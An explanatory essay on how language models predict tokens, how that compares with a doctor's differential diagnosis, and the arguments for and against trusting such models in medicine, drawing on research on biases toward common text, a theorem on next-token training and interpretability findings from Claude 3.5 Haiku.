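# Language models as prediction engines, and what this implies about their reliability in medicine and other expert fields

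## What language models predict, and what a differential diagnosis is

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question, a set of patient notes or half a sentence, it produces words that could plausibly follow, and products such as ChatGPT turn that ability into a conversation. Doctors use these products to draft notes, summarise records and think through diagnoses. Lawyers, mathematicians and forecasters use them too. People disagree about how far to trust the results, and part of the disagreement is about the fact that developers train the models to predict text. Doctors also make predictions when they work out what is probably wrong with a patient, so it helps to know what each kind of prediction involves.

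### Tokens and probabilities

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or a marker for the start or end of a text. Williamson's lecture notes for mathematicians, *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), give the example "I've never tickled an echidna!", which splits into ten tokens. The word "never" stays whole, "tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na".

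Every language model has a fixed list of tokens. Next-token prediction means assigning each token on that list a probability of coming next, given all the text so far. The probabilities add up to 1. *How to bring generative AI to oncology practice* (Truhn and Kather, 2026) gives a medical example in which a note describes a patient with untreated prostate cancer and breaks off at the words "the PSA level is" (PSA is a protein in the blood that prostate cancer tends to raise). A trained model gives "elevated" a higher probability than "low".

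The idea predates computers that could make much use of it. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon produced imitation English by hand. According to Williamson, Shannon opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had just written, and copied down the next word. One result began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Neighbouring words fit together, but the whole makes no sense because each choice depends on only one earlier word. Counting longer phrases helps only a little, since most phrases of even a few words have never occurred anywhere. Williamson could not find "tickled an echidna" on the web with Google. A language model is instead a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, which gives probabilities even for sequences that nobody has written before.

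### How pretraining scores a prediction

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts existing text well. The score they use comes from the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

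P(text) = product of P(token | earlier tokens)

The vertical bar reads "given", and a probability of this form is a conditional probability.

Suppose a note consists of three tokens, "chest pain eased", and the model gives "chest" a probability of 0.1 at the start of the note, "pain" 0.8 after "chest", and "eased" 0.05 after "chest pain". The probability of the whole note is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.004. Products like this become tiny for long texts, so developers work with the negative logarithm of each probability, which is close to zero when the probability is high and large when it is low. The three values are about 2.30, 0.22 and 3.00, and their average, 1.84, is the pretraining loss on this note. If adjusting the parameters raises the probability of "eased" to 0.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 1.38.

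Training repeats that kind of adjustment over an enormous body of text. At each step, a computer calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and makes it. Williamson shows how a small network continues the words "to be or not" at different stages of training on Shakespeare. After 200 steps, the output is close to random letters. After 2,400 steps, it is "to be or not to be some of you shall know", which resembles English verse of the period, though Shakespeare didn't write it. The loss never reaches zero, even for a perfect predictor, because a writer could nearly always have continued in more than one way.

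The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token the writer wrote, with no separate term for whether the sentence is true. But predicting the next token well can take a great deal of knowledge. Williamson contrasts the opening of a story about a monkey, where a reader can only make reasonable guesses at a hidden word, with a page from a geometry textbook, where the hidden token is the name of a point. A reader who can follow the proof on the previous page will name the point with near certainty, but other readers won't.

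### From probabilities to an answer

To turn the model's probabilities into an answer, another piece of software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks the marker that ends the reply. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the usual ways of picking. Suppose that after "the PSA level is" the model gives "elevated" a probability of 0.70, "high" 0.20 and "normal" 0.06, with the rest spread over other tokens. Greedy selection takes "elevated" every time. Temperature sampling sharpens or flattens the probabilities, depending on a setting called the temperature, then draws a token at random in proportion to them. A high temperature flattens them, so "normal" comes up more often. Top-p sampling discards the least likely tokens before drawing, so with p set to 0.9, only "elevated" and "high" remain.

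As Lin emphasises, a reply is a single sample from a distribution, so asking the same question again may produce a different reply. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text that the next prediction depends on. If the model happens to sample "normal" for a patient's PSA, the rest of the answer continues on the premise that the patient's PSA is normal.

### Base model, assistant and deployed system

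A base model is one that has only been pretrained. Williamson likens it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to produce insults, lies or gibberish as the pages it was trained on. Given a medical question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, human ratings or automatically checked results. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, rather than just adding a removable filter.

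Doctors use a deployed system, which combines the assistant with standing instructions, safety filters and often a search function or other tools. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an introduction for clinicians in the Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine, shows why these additions matter. Asked about a Californian dairy farmer with a flu-like illness, a model whose training text ended in late 2024 might leave out bird flu, because it has no record of the American cases. A system that can search current sources could find them. The article also describes an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, choosing an antibiotic for pneumonia. It looks up the guideline, checks the patient's kidney function and medication list, and consults a drug-interaction checker before recommending a drug and dose. The agent still relies on next-token prediction each time it calls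 the model.

### What a doctor does with a differential diagnosis

A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, and also the process of narrowing that list. In *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a chapter of the Merck Manual, Mandell (2024) compares the process to science. The doctor forms hypotheses from the main complaint and the patient's age and sex, mostly by recognising patterns, and then tests them. The doctor first asks questions and does a physical examination, then orders laboratory tests and scans if doubt remains and the result would change what the doctor does.

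The manual's running case is a 50-year-old smoker with high blood pressure, diabetes and chest pain. The leading suspect is an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle. A heart attack with ST-segment elevation, named after its trace on an electrocardiogram (ECG), has its own line. Well down the list is pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. The doctor then learns that the patient's leg is painful and swollen, and the ECG and chest X-ray come back normal. A swollen leg suggests a clot that could have travelled, so a CT scan of the chest arteries comes next. It shows a defect typical of an embolism, and a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, is normal. MSD Manuals' *Hypothetical Differential Diagnosis and Pre-Test and Post-Test Probabilities for Chest Pain* puts numbers on each stage:

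| Possible cause | At the start | After leg findings, ECG and X-ray | After CT scan and troponin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome | 40% | 28% | 1% |
| Heart attack with ST-segment elevation | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Chest wall pain | 30% | 20% | under 1% |
| Pulmonary embolism | 5% | 50% | 98% |
| Tear in the wall of the aorta | under 3% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Collapsed lung | under 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

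The pre-test probability of a disease is its probability before a test result is known, and the post-test probability is its probability afterwards. The terms are relative to the test, so 50% is the post-test probability of embolism after the ECG and X-ray, and the pre-test probability for the CT scan. Bayes' rule converts a pre-test probability into a post-test probability.

The opening column reflects the base rate, which is how common a condition is in the relevant group before considering the individual's findings. The base rate varies a good deal with where patients seek care. The Heart Foundation's *Australian clinical guideline for diagnosing and managing acute coronary syndromes 2025* (2025) reports that among emergency patients with chest pain and a suspected acute coronary syndrome, fewer than 5% have a heart attack with ST-segment elevation, a further 10–20% have another acute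 coronary syndrome, and 50–60% have nothing wrong with the heart. McConaghy's *Acute Chest Pain in Adults* (2020) reports that among patients who see a family doctor for chest pain, only 2–4% have a heart attack or unstable angina (the other main acute coronary syndrome), while 20–50% have pain from the chest wall.

A doctor adjusts the base rate for the patient's own features to get a pre-test probability. Andreotti, Thiele and colleagues (2026), in *Great debate*, describe a 53-year-old man with chest pain on exertion who smokes, has diabetes and high blood pressure, and whose father had a heart attack at 49. The scoring model in the European guidelines puts his probability of a significantly narrowed coronary artery at 17%. A simpler method from 1979 tends to overestimate this probability for today's patients, because a smaller share of the people doctors now refer for tests have the disease.

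The neat percentages are for teaching. Mandell concedes that doctors often know the inputs only roughly, if at all, and that many use phrases such as "highly likely" instead. More than one diagnosis on the list may be correct, and sometimes none is confirmed. A breathless patient with chronic lung disease may have both a flare-up and an embolism, and McConaghy notes that up to 15% of patients with chest pain in primary care never get a definite diagnosis.

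### What it means to be reliable

A model is reliable for a stated use if its answers are accurate, consistent and well calibrated enough for that use. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. Consistency is giving the same answer when the same case is repeated or reworded. The Cleveland Clinic Journal article recommends checking this by asking the model the same clinical question in two ways. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the diagnoses it gives an 80% probability turn out to be right.

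These can come apart. A system that misses every pulmonary embolism is perfectly consistent. One that names the right cause in 80 cases out of 100 and declares itself certain in all of them is fairly accurate and badly calibrated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average score cannot separate a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random equally often. A hospital could keep the known problem cases away from the first system, but would have no such remedy for the second. (Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "reliability" for properties other than accuracy. In a clinic it would be strange to leave accuracy out.)

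To be useful, well-calibrated probabilities also need discrimination, which means giving true cases higher scores than false ones. A program that told every patient with chest pain in a family practice that the chance of a heart attack or unstable angina was 3% would be about right on average, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide whom to send to hospital, because every patient would get the same score. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists both calibration and discrimination as part of how predictable a system is.

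How much of each property a model needs depends on the task. In *The limits of large language models in clinical practice*, Rogoff and Ivashenka (2026) would let a model draft discharge summaries and referral letters for a clinician to correct, but would not let it diagnose a new condition or make triage decisions (who needs care first) on its own. An error rate that adds a few minutes of editing to a letter could lead to a death in triage. The need for consistency also varies. A doctor who wants ideas for a puzzling case may welcome a different list on the second try, but two emergency patients with identical findings should get the same advice.

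### The two arguments

According to the objection from next-token prediction, language models generate the next likely word and are, in Rogoff and Ivashenka's words, "not clinical reasoning engines." The physician Jay Anders summarizes the point as "It predicts" in *AI Can Predict. It Cannot Practice Medicine. That's an Architecture Problem*. On this view, doctors and other experts cannot rely on language models for their work, however fluent the answers are.

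One argument for using language models in diagnosis is that prediction is the right operation, because a differential diagnosis is itself a prediction of what is likely given the findings. Truhn and Kather similarly describe the correct treatment decision as the completion of a patient's clinical narrative.

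## The argument that a next-token predictor cannot be reliable

The objection from next-token prediction is older than ChatGPT. Its best-known slogan comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of ever-larger language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot," meaning a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training text, according to how words tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning." Stochastic means involving chance, and a parrot repeats phrases that it doesn't understand.

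Bender and colleagues argued that language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so they concluded that a model has no access to the meanings. They thought readers easily miss this because people interpret fluent text by imagining a writer with beliefs and intentions. They had models such as GPT-3 in mind, and post-training was then at an early stage. Lin adds that the phrase "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for a broader critique, which also covered the origins of the training data and the harms of human-like text. Other people later turned it into a general theory of what language models are.

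Someone can accept the description and still think the models are useful. In Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* (February 2026), a critic of AI in schools calls the metaphor close to perfect but grants that millions of people find the output useful. Critics who raise the objection in medicine go further and conclude that doctors should not use the models for diagnosis.

### The objection in medicine

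A 2026 article on the medical website DocCheck applies the slogan to differential diagnosis. It argues that a language model can only calculate the probability of the next word, while a doctor has to exclude conditions systematically, starting with those that could kill the patient, and recognise whether a symptom points to one disease or could point to dozens. It argues that the risk is especially high with rare diseases, because they seldom appear in the training text and the model will supply a more probable word instead.

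The article's remedy is an ontology, a structured network of medical facts. A separate program would look up the diagnosis there, and the language model would only put the result into readable prose. The example is the ICD-10, an international list of disease codes, which places an unspecified heart attack (I21.9) under heart attacks (I21), and those under heart disease caused by poor blood supply (I20–I25). These links are certain, as the article emphasises, but they don't help a doctor decide whether a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack.

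Rogoff and Ivashenka, a professor of entrepreneurship and a biotechnology investment expert, give a longer list of things language models cannot do. They say the models do not know how diseases work, do not perform "true Bayesian reasoning" and do not adjust when given new facts. The last claim is too strong, because adding a mention of a swollen leg to a note about chest pain changes a model's probabilities for the words that follow. Researchers have to measure whether it changes them by the right amount.

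Anders is more concerned with repeatability. He says clinical logic must "return the same answer every time", so a warning about a drug interaction can't appear one day and be missing the next. He would have a rule-based program raise the warning and a language model explain it. Anders is chief medical officer of Medicomp Systems, a vendor of rule-based clinical software, so he has a commercial interest in this division of labour. It may still be a good one for drug warnings, where a fixed rule exists. He is less convincing when he extends it to diagnosis and writes that whether the record supports a diagnosis is never a matter of probability. In the Merck Manual's running case, the patient with the swollen leg had a 50% chance of a pulmonary embolism before the CT scan. A yes-or-no rule applied at that point would have discarded the probability that made the scan worth ordering.

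### Four arguments under one slogan

These critics combine four arguments that depend on different facts. The argument from training is that a system trained to predict text can do only what word patterns support. The argument from understanding is that a model that has learned from text alone has no contact with the bodies and drugs the text describes. The argument from chance is that software picks the words partly at random, so the same patient could get two different answers. The argument from fluency is that readers overlook mistakes in polished prose. DocCheck's article relies mostly on the argument from training and Anders on the argument from chance, while Bender and colleagues combine the arguments from understanding and fluency.

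Any of the four worries could be right while the others are wrong. Switching to greedy selection would remove the random draw, but the model would still have learned from text alone. The worry about fluency also applies to a smooth-talking human consultant, who had no next-token training. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) distinguishes even the two slogans that people most often treat as one. A parrot mimics sounds without predicting words, and a mechanism that predicts words could, in principle, also use their meanings.

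### The step from "trained to predict text" to "only word statistics"

Written out in full, the argument from training has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. A system trained to predict the next token can do only what word statistics allow.
3. Word statistics are not enough for expert work such as diagnosis.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot do expert work reliably.

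The first premise is true of pretraining but leaves out post-training. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which infers a limit on what the model can do from how developers made it.

Whether the second premise is plausible depends on what "word statistics" means. In a narrow sense, it means counts of which words tend to follow which, as in Shannon's hand-made imitation English. The third premise then holds, because nobody should trust such counts with a diagnosis, but the second is false, because a language model isn't limited to them. In a wide sense, word statistics include the probability of any continuation given any preceding text. The second premise is then true of a base model almost by definition, but the third is doubtful. The probability that a particular case report ends with "pulmonary embolism" is also a word statistic, and estimating it well may take a lot of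 medical knowledge. The argument seems to work only if the phrase changes meaning between the two premises. The forum post *Against LLM reductionism* similarly objects that the phrase "just autocomplete" suggests that models only memorise and cannot generalise, although neither follows from how developers train them.

A mathematical result also counts against the narrow reading. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) examines how well a model trained one token at a time can produce the next *k* tokens together. The proof builds on a classical theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Yao. If some small program can tell stretches of the model's text from real text, it detects a regularity that the model does not capture, and the proof shows how to use that regularity to lower the next-token loss. So if no such improvement remains, no program of that kind can tell the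 two apart.

Suppose a model wrote case reports in which the final diagnosis clashed with the opening symptoms more often than in real reports, and a simple program could detect the clash. The model could then lower its loss by making the diagnosis fit the symptoms more often. Training therefore favors consistency across long passages, even though the loss is calculated one token at a time. However, the model is trained to match real text, including doctors' mistakes, and actual training stops well short of the lowest possible loss.

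Another mathematical version of the objection is that errors build up. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, independently of the others. A 500-token answer would then be free of mistakes only about 0.7% of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times). A related problem occurs in self-driving cars that learn by imitating human drivers and slowly drift off the road. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-token prediction as this kind of imitation. If the model's formula can represent the true probabilities exactly, next-token training can avoid the build-up entirely. If it can't, errors can grow, and changes to the training method can reduce the growth only up to a limit, unless developers accept impractical amounts of computation. Real models surely can't represent the probabilities exactly, so the worry is legitimate.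 But the 0.7% figure comes from assuming that errors are independent and that every mistake ruins the answer, and neither assumption follows from next-token prediction.

### What "just" leaves out

Grzankowski and colleagues object to the word "just" in "just a next-token predictor". They argue that if the most basic description were always the right one, we should say the system does arithmetic rather than that it predicts tokens. People call it a next-token predictor because developers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted tokens. By the same reasoning, once developers have adjusted it further so that it answers questions well, it is also a question answerer.

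Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate this with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but children played with it and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it better for play, so it is now a toy. WD-40, they say, is still a water displacer even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its maker designed it to displace water and has kept the basic formula much the same. Language models resemble Play-Doh because post-training changes the product to suit its new use.

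Their other argument compares the slogan with the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins popularized. On this view, natural selection acts only on genes. Critics replied that this leaves out things biologists need to explain. For example, some "selfish" stretches of DNA spread by copying themselves while disrupting the genome that carries them, and biologists can only describe that conflict by looking at both the stretch of DNA and the whole genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the units that evolution copies, from interactors, such as whole organisms, whose interactions with their environment determine which replicators spread.

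In the comparison, tokens correspond to genes. Next-token prediction explains how a model assembles an answer, but not why the answer as a whole is coherent. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine one model trained to answer baseball questions and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so next-token prediction can't explain why the baseball model is bad at describing how to whisk an egg. Any explanation has to include what each model has learned about how words, sentences and topics relate.

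The baseball and baking models are a good answer to the argument from training, since they show that two systems with the same objective can be good at completely different things. But they don't show that any actual model is good at medicine. A system can also have a function without performing it reliably. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, and a chatbot can really have the function of giving medical advice and still give bad advice.

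Kelsey Piper disputes the first premise in *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026). She calls the slogan "highbrow misinformation", a term for claims that mislead even though they are rarely technically false. To show what a pure text predictor does, she asked the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, who was president in 1880. It continued the sentence with an invented politician who resigned "under fire". A model post-trained as an assistant would answer the question.

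Piper admits that GPT-2 is a weak predictor, which she chose because it runs on a laptop. Her comparison therefore mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of using a much smaller model. A reader commented on the essay that models at every stage of production are next-token predictors, and that post-training only shifts the probabilities. Both are partly right. An assistant still produces its answer token by token, but its developers no longer choose its parameters only for how well they predict existing text. How much ability comes from each stage is an empirical question, which can't be settled by calling the model a next-token predictor.

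Lin accepts that "next-token predictor" accurately describes the mechanism but objects to using it as a complete account of a deployed system. His example is GeneGPT, which connected a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. DocCheck's article and Anders recommend a similar approach, joining a language model to a trustworthy source of facts. The critics' remedy therefore depends on Lin's point that next-token prediction inside a system doesn't determine how reliable the whole system is.

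### Confusing levels, and the comparison with the brain

In a February 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander argues that calling a model a next-token predictor confuses the process that shaped it with how it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is thinking about the maths. Similarly, training rewarded the model for predicting tokens, but the procedures it learned need not resemble guessing from word frequencies. He cites Anthropic's finding that its model Claude's method for predicting where a line of text will end involves comparing positions on curves in a six-dimensional space.

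Cognitive scientists make this point more exactly. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) borrows three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves (computational), the procedure it uses (algorithmic), and the physical parts that carry out the procedure (implementation). Next-token prediction belongs to the computational level. The paper compares it to the aerodynamics of flight, which every bird must obey, although some flap and others soar. Likewise, the training objective doesn't reveal which procedure a model uses to predict, but the second premise of the argument from training is a claim about that procedure.

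Alexander also compares models with brains. According to predictive coding, an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. Alexander calls this a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token prediction. The best way to predict what a tiger will do in the next second is to know about tigers, so prediction leads to knowledge. If the theory is right, human expertise comes from a prediction objective, so having such an objective can't rule out expertise.

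But comparing language models to brains can't show that the models have expertise. If predictive coding is true, it describes both a first-year medical student's brain and a cardiologist's, so it can't explain why the cardiologist reads ECGs better. GPT-2 and the strongest models of 2026 also share a pretraining objective, yet their abilities differ greatly. A learner's abilities depend on what it learns from, how large it is and what practice it gets. A doctor learns from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, while a model in pretraining learns from a fixed body of text. Alexander himself expects some differences between the procedures of brains and models, and thinks some of them might be important. The point about levels will hold even if neuroscientists reject predictive coding, since it depends only on the distinction between an objective and a procedure.

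### Errors that the training objective predicts

Alexander's comparison with evolution also suggests that the objection is partly right. Evolution left traces in the human body that only its history explains. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) give the example of lower back pain, which people get partly because the basic mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs. They expected next-token prediction to leave similar traces in language models. In particular, they predicted that models would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where it doesn't matter how common the answer is.

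One of their tests used a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times more common on the internet than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time for lists of 30 letters and 17% for lists of 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

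Bayes' rule helps explain the pattern. A predictor with only a rough idea of what the coded message says has to combine that evidence with how likely each candidate sentence is to appear in text. When the evidence is weak, the predictor outputs the more likely sentence.

Training models to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. It did far better than earlier models on rare versions of tasks, and on the original tests it scored about as well on rare versions as on common ones. The gap reappeared when the tasks got harder, for example when the model had to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. On the cipher, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for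 the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. These models are two or more years old, so the percentages are no guide to current systems. But the bias towards likely text persisted after a major change in training, so there is good reason to test for it in newer models.

In medicine, the same lean would produce mistakes that favour familiar-sounding answers. This gives a more defensible version of DocCheck's worry about rare diseases, in which errors are more likely but not inevitable. In the cipher task, how common a sentence is has no bearing on what the coded message says. In diagnosis, however, a patient is more likely to have a common disease than a rare one, so a lean towards common diseases would often be correct. It would do harm when the findings were strong enough to outweigh the base rate and the model still gave the usual answer, or when writers mention a disease much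 more or less often than patients get it.

### Understanding, chance and fluency

The argument from understanding moves from a fact about training text to a claim about what models can learn from it, a step that only experiments can justify. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest starting from the sceptical view and trying to refute it. They use the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine, called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up replies its makers prepared for every possible question. Most philosophers agree that such a machine wouldn't be intelligent, however well it spoke. A language model that had memorised a medical exam could likewise pass it without understanding medicine. Millière and Buckner think that models are more than Blockheads, since they can blend learned patterns into new outputs, but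 doctors still need evidence from cases that couldn't have been in the training text.

Models could be reliable even if they understood nothing. A blood glucose meter doesn't understand diabetes, but doctors rely on it because people have measured its errors. The lack of understanding would be a bigger problem for a language model, which has to deal with unusual cases that no one tested in advance. Rogoff and Ivashenka's point about "true Bayesian reasoning" has a similar limit. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite didn't add up to 1. People's judgments deviate from the rules of probability in similar ways, so this failing alone doesn't show that a model is less reliable than a doctor.

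Greedy selection would answer Anders's version of the argument from chance, but it would not improve accuracy, and a doctor who worded the question differently might still get a different reply. The important measure for patients is how often a change in the answer would change their treatment, which only repeated tests on realistic cases can show.

The argument from fluency concerns how readers respond to text, so it doesn't depend on next-token prediction. Bender and colleagues describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. A fluent translation lacks the clumsy wording that can warn readers of an error. Rogoff and Ivashenka expect the same problem in busy clinics. Researchers could test this by planting errors in polished and unpolished answers and counting how many errors doctors catch in each. The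 result would also matter for the systems that DocCheck's article and Anders propose, because if a language model misstates a warning from a rule-based program, the doctor sees the model's wording but not the program's correct output.

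## What prediction training builds, and what later training changes

According to the argument from training, there is a limit to what a system can learn by predicting text. In one popular version, a model can't know more than the people who wrote the text, so a model trained on doctors' notes could never know more medicine than the doctors did. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, replies that predicting a text is sometimes much harder than writing it.

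### Why predicting can be harder than writing

The post borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI. In it, doctors are seeing patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes both down. The doctor needs no insight to write "fever", having just read the thermometer. A language model predicting these notes has to give "fever" a high probability before it sees the word.

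Suppose that 30% of all coughing patients develop a fever, but 90% of coughing bat farmers do. A model that has learned only how often coughs lead to fevers gives fever a probability of 0.3 in every note, and its average loss on that prediction in the bat farmers' notes is 1.12. A model that has also learned the link between bat farming and fever gives a probability of 0.9 in those notes, and its average loss is 0.33. Training therefore pushes the parameters towards using the information about bats.

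For a single sentence, this would be just another word pattern, but real notes vary a lot. One patient handled the bats three weeks ago and another yesterday. One is already taking a drug that works, and one is a child whose mother keeps the bats. Few of these combinations will have appeared before in exactly that form, so stored word pairs soon stop helping. A compact description of how the disease spreads, how long symptoms take to appear and what stops it would help with all of them. The AGI Friday post concludes that as predictions become more accurate, the network at some point develops a theory of the disease, even though the doctors never had one.

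Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, suggests how training could find such a theory. An experimenter changes one circumstance, keeps the others fixed and watches what happens. A huge and varied body of text contains many such comparisons, for example notes on coughing farmers who keep bats and on coughing farmers who keep sheep. Pietsch adds that the training text must be adequately chosen, a condition that medical notes often don't meet. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so the notes may link a helpful drug with death.

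Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used a detective novel to make the same point in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. The novelist already knows the name, but a reader has to follow the clues to predict it. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky repeats Sutskever's summary that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow."

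Yudkowsky also distinguishes predicting human errors from being prone to them. If a tired doctor tends to write "muscle strain" in the notes of patients who have a blood clot, the best predictor of those notes will give "muscle strain" a high probability. It may do so even if it internally distinguishes the patients with clots from the rest. A base model's answer can therefore be less accurate than its internal information would allow.

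These arguments are about abilities that would lower the loss, which a given model may never have learned. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay conceded that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system can reach, but defended the narrower conclusion that the objective keeps favouring improvements after a model reaches human ability. Yudkowsky's own example of an ability a model may not learn involves a list of numbers, each followed by its prime factors. Anyone can write such a list by multiplying primes together, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to succeed when the primes are large.

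The bat farmers' disease is hard to learn for a different reason. It hardly affects the average loss. If a word that depends on the disease comes up once in ten million tokens, learning about the bats lowers the average loss by less than one ten-millionth. Using the same parameters to store something common could lower it more. And if no doctor asked the patients about bats, the clue isn't in the text.

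The AGI Friday post gives an example of a model that had not learned enough. Its author asked an old Llama model from Facebook how many faces each piece has when you cut a cube in half. The model answered three, which is half the number of faces on a whole cube. Current models correctly answer six.

### A theorem and its conditions

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, by Xinyuan Cao and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, proves part of the argument mathematically. It considers checkers, small programs that read a passage and the *k* tokens after it and flag continuations they classify as a model's. A checker's advantage is how much more often it flags the model's continuations than real ones, averaged over every place in every document where a continuation could start. Cao and Vempala show that, for any *k* and any ε above zero, minimising the loss can produce a model against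 which no checker up to a chosen size has an advantage above ε. For example, if ε is 0.01 and such a checker flags 2% of real continuations, it will flag at most 3% of the model's.

If a checker succeeds, making the continuations it flags less likely lowers the loss by at least ε²/4*k* per token, which is 0.00005 when *k* is 50 and ε is 0.1. So developers could train one network to the lowest loss for its size, train a slightly larger one, and see whether the loss falls by that much. If it doesn't, then with high probability no such checker exists, not even one that nobody has written or thought of.

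This result depends on conditions that the products doctors use may not meet. Cao and Vempala prove it for recurrent neural networks, an older design that carries a running memory from one token to the next. Most current language models are transformers, which can access every earlier token directly. The proof also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

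Running time is also a problem, because the bound on it grows exponentially with *k*, while the size of the network grows moderately. The theorem can therefore hold even though some texts are practically impossible to predict. Cao and Vempala's example is again a list of a number's prime factors. A checker can verify the list by multiplying the factors, but no practical model can find them if the number is large enough.

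For medicine, the averaging may matter more than any of these. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a rare disease accounts for 0.5% of the places where a continuation could start. A model could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy the theorem, because those errors would raise the average by at most 0.005.

### What researchers have found inside models

Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that a model's training objective doesn't reveal the procedure the model learns. If he is right, researchers have to look for that procedure directly. The most detailed attempt that includes medical cases is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024.

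A single artificial neuron in a language model usually plays a part in many unrelated things, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million "features", most of them inactive at any moment. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or high blood pressure. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features activated which others on the way to the answer. They then suppressed or boosted those features in the original model and checked whether the answer changed as they expected from the trace.

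In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would not have had that effect if the model had relied only on a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin", although the trace showed that such a link was also working alongside the two steps.

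The main medical case was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98, and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Given the choice of one other symptom to ask about, the model chose visual disturbances. This was a good choice because her findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and disturbed vision is one of its warning signs.

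Features for preeclampsia were active before the model produced its answer, although the word "preeclampsia" did not appear in the prompt. The pregnancy activated them most strongly, followed by the blood pressure, and the other findings contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which can also cause pain in that spot, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. So the model represented both a leading diagnosis and an alternative, and the symptom it asked about depended on which was stronger.

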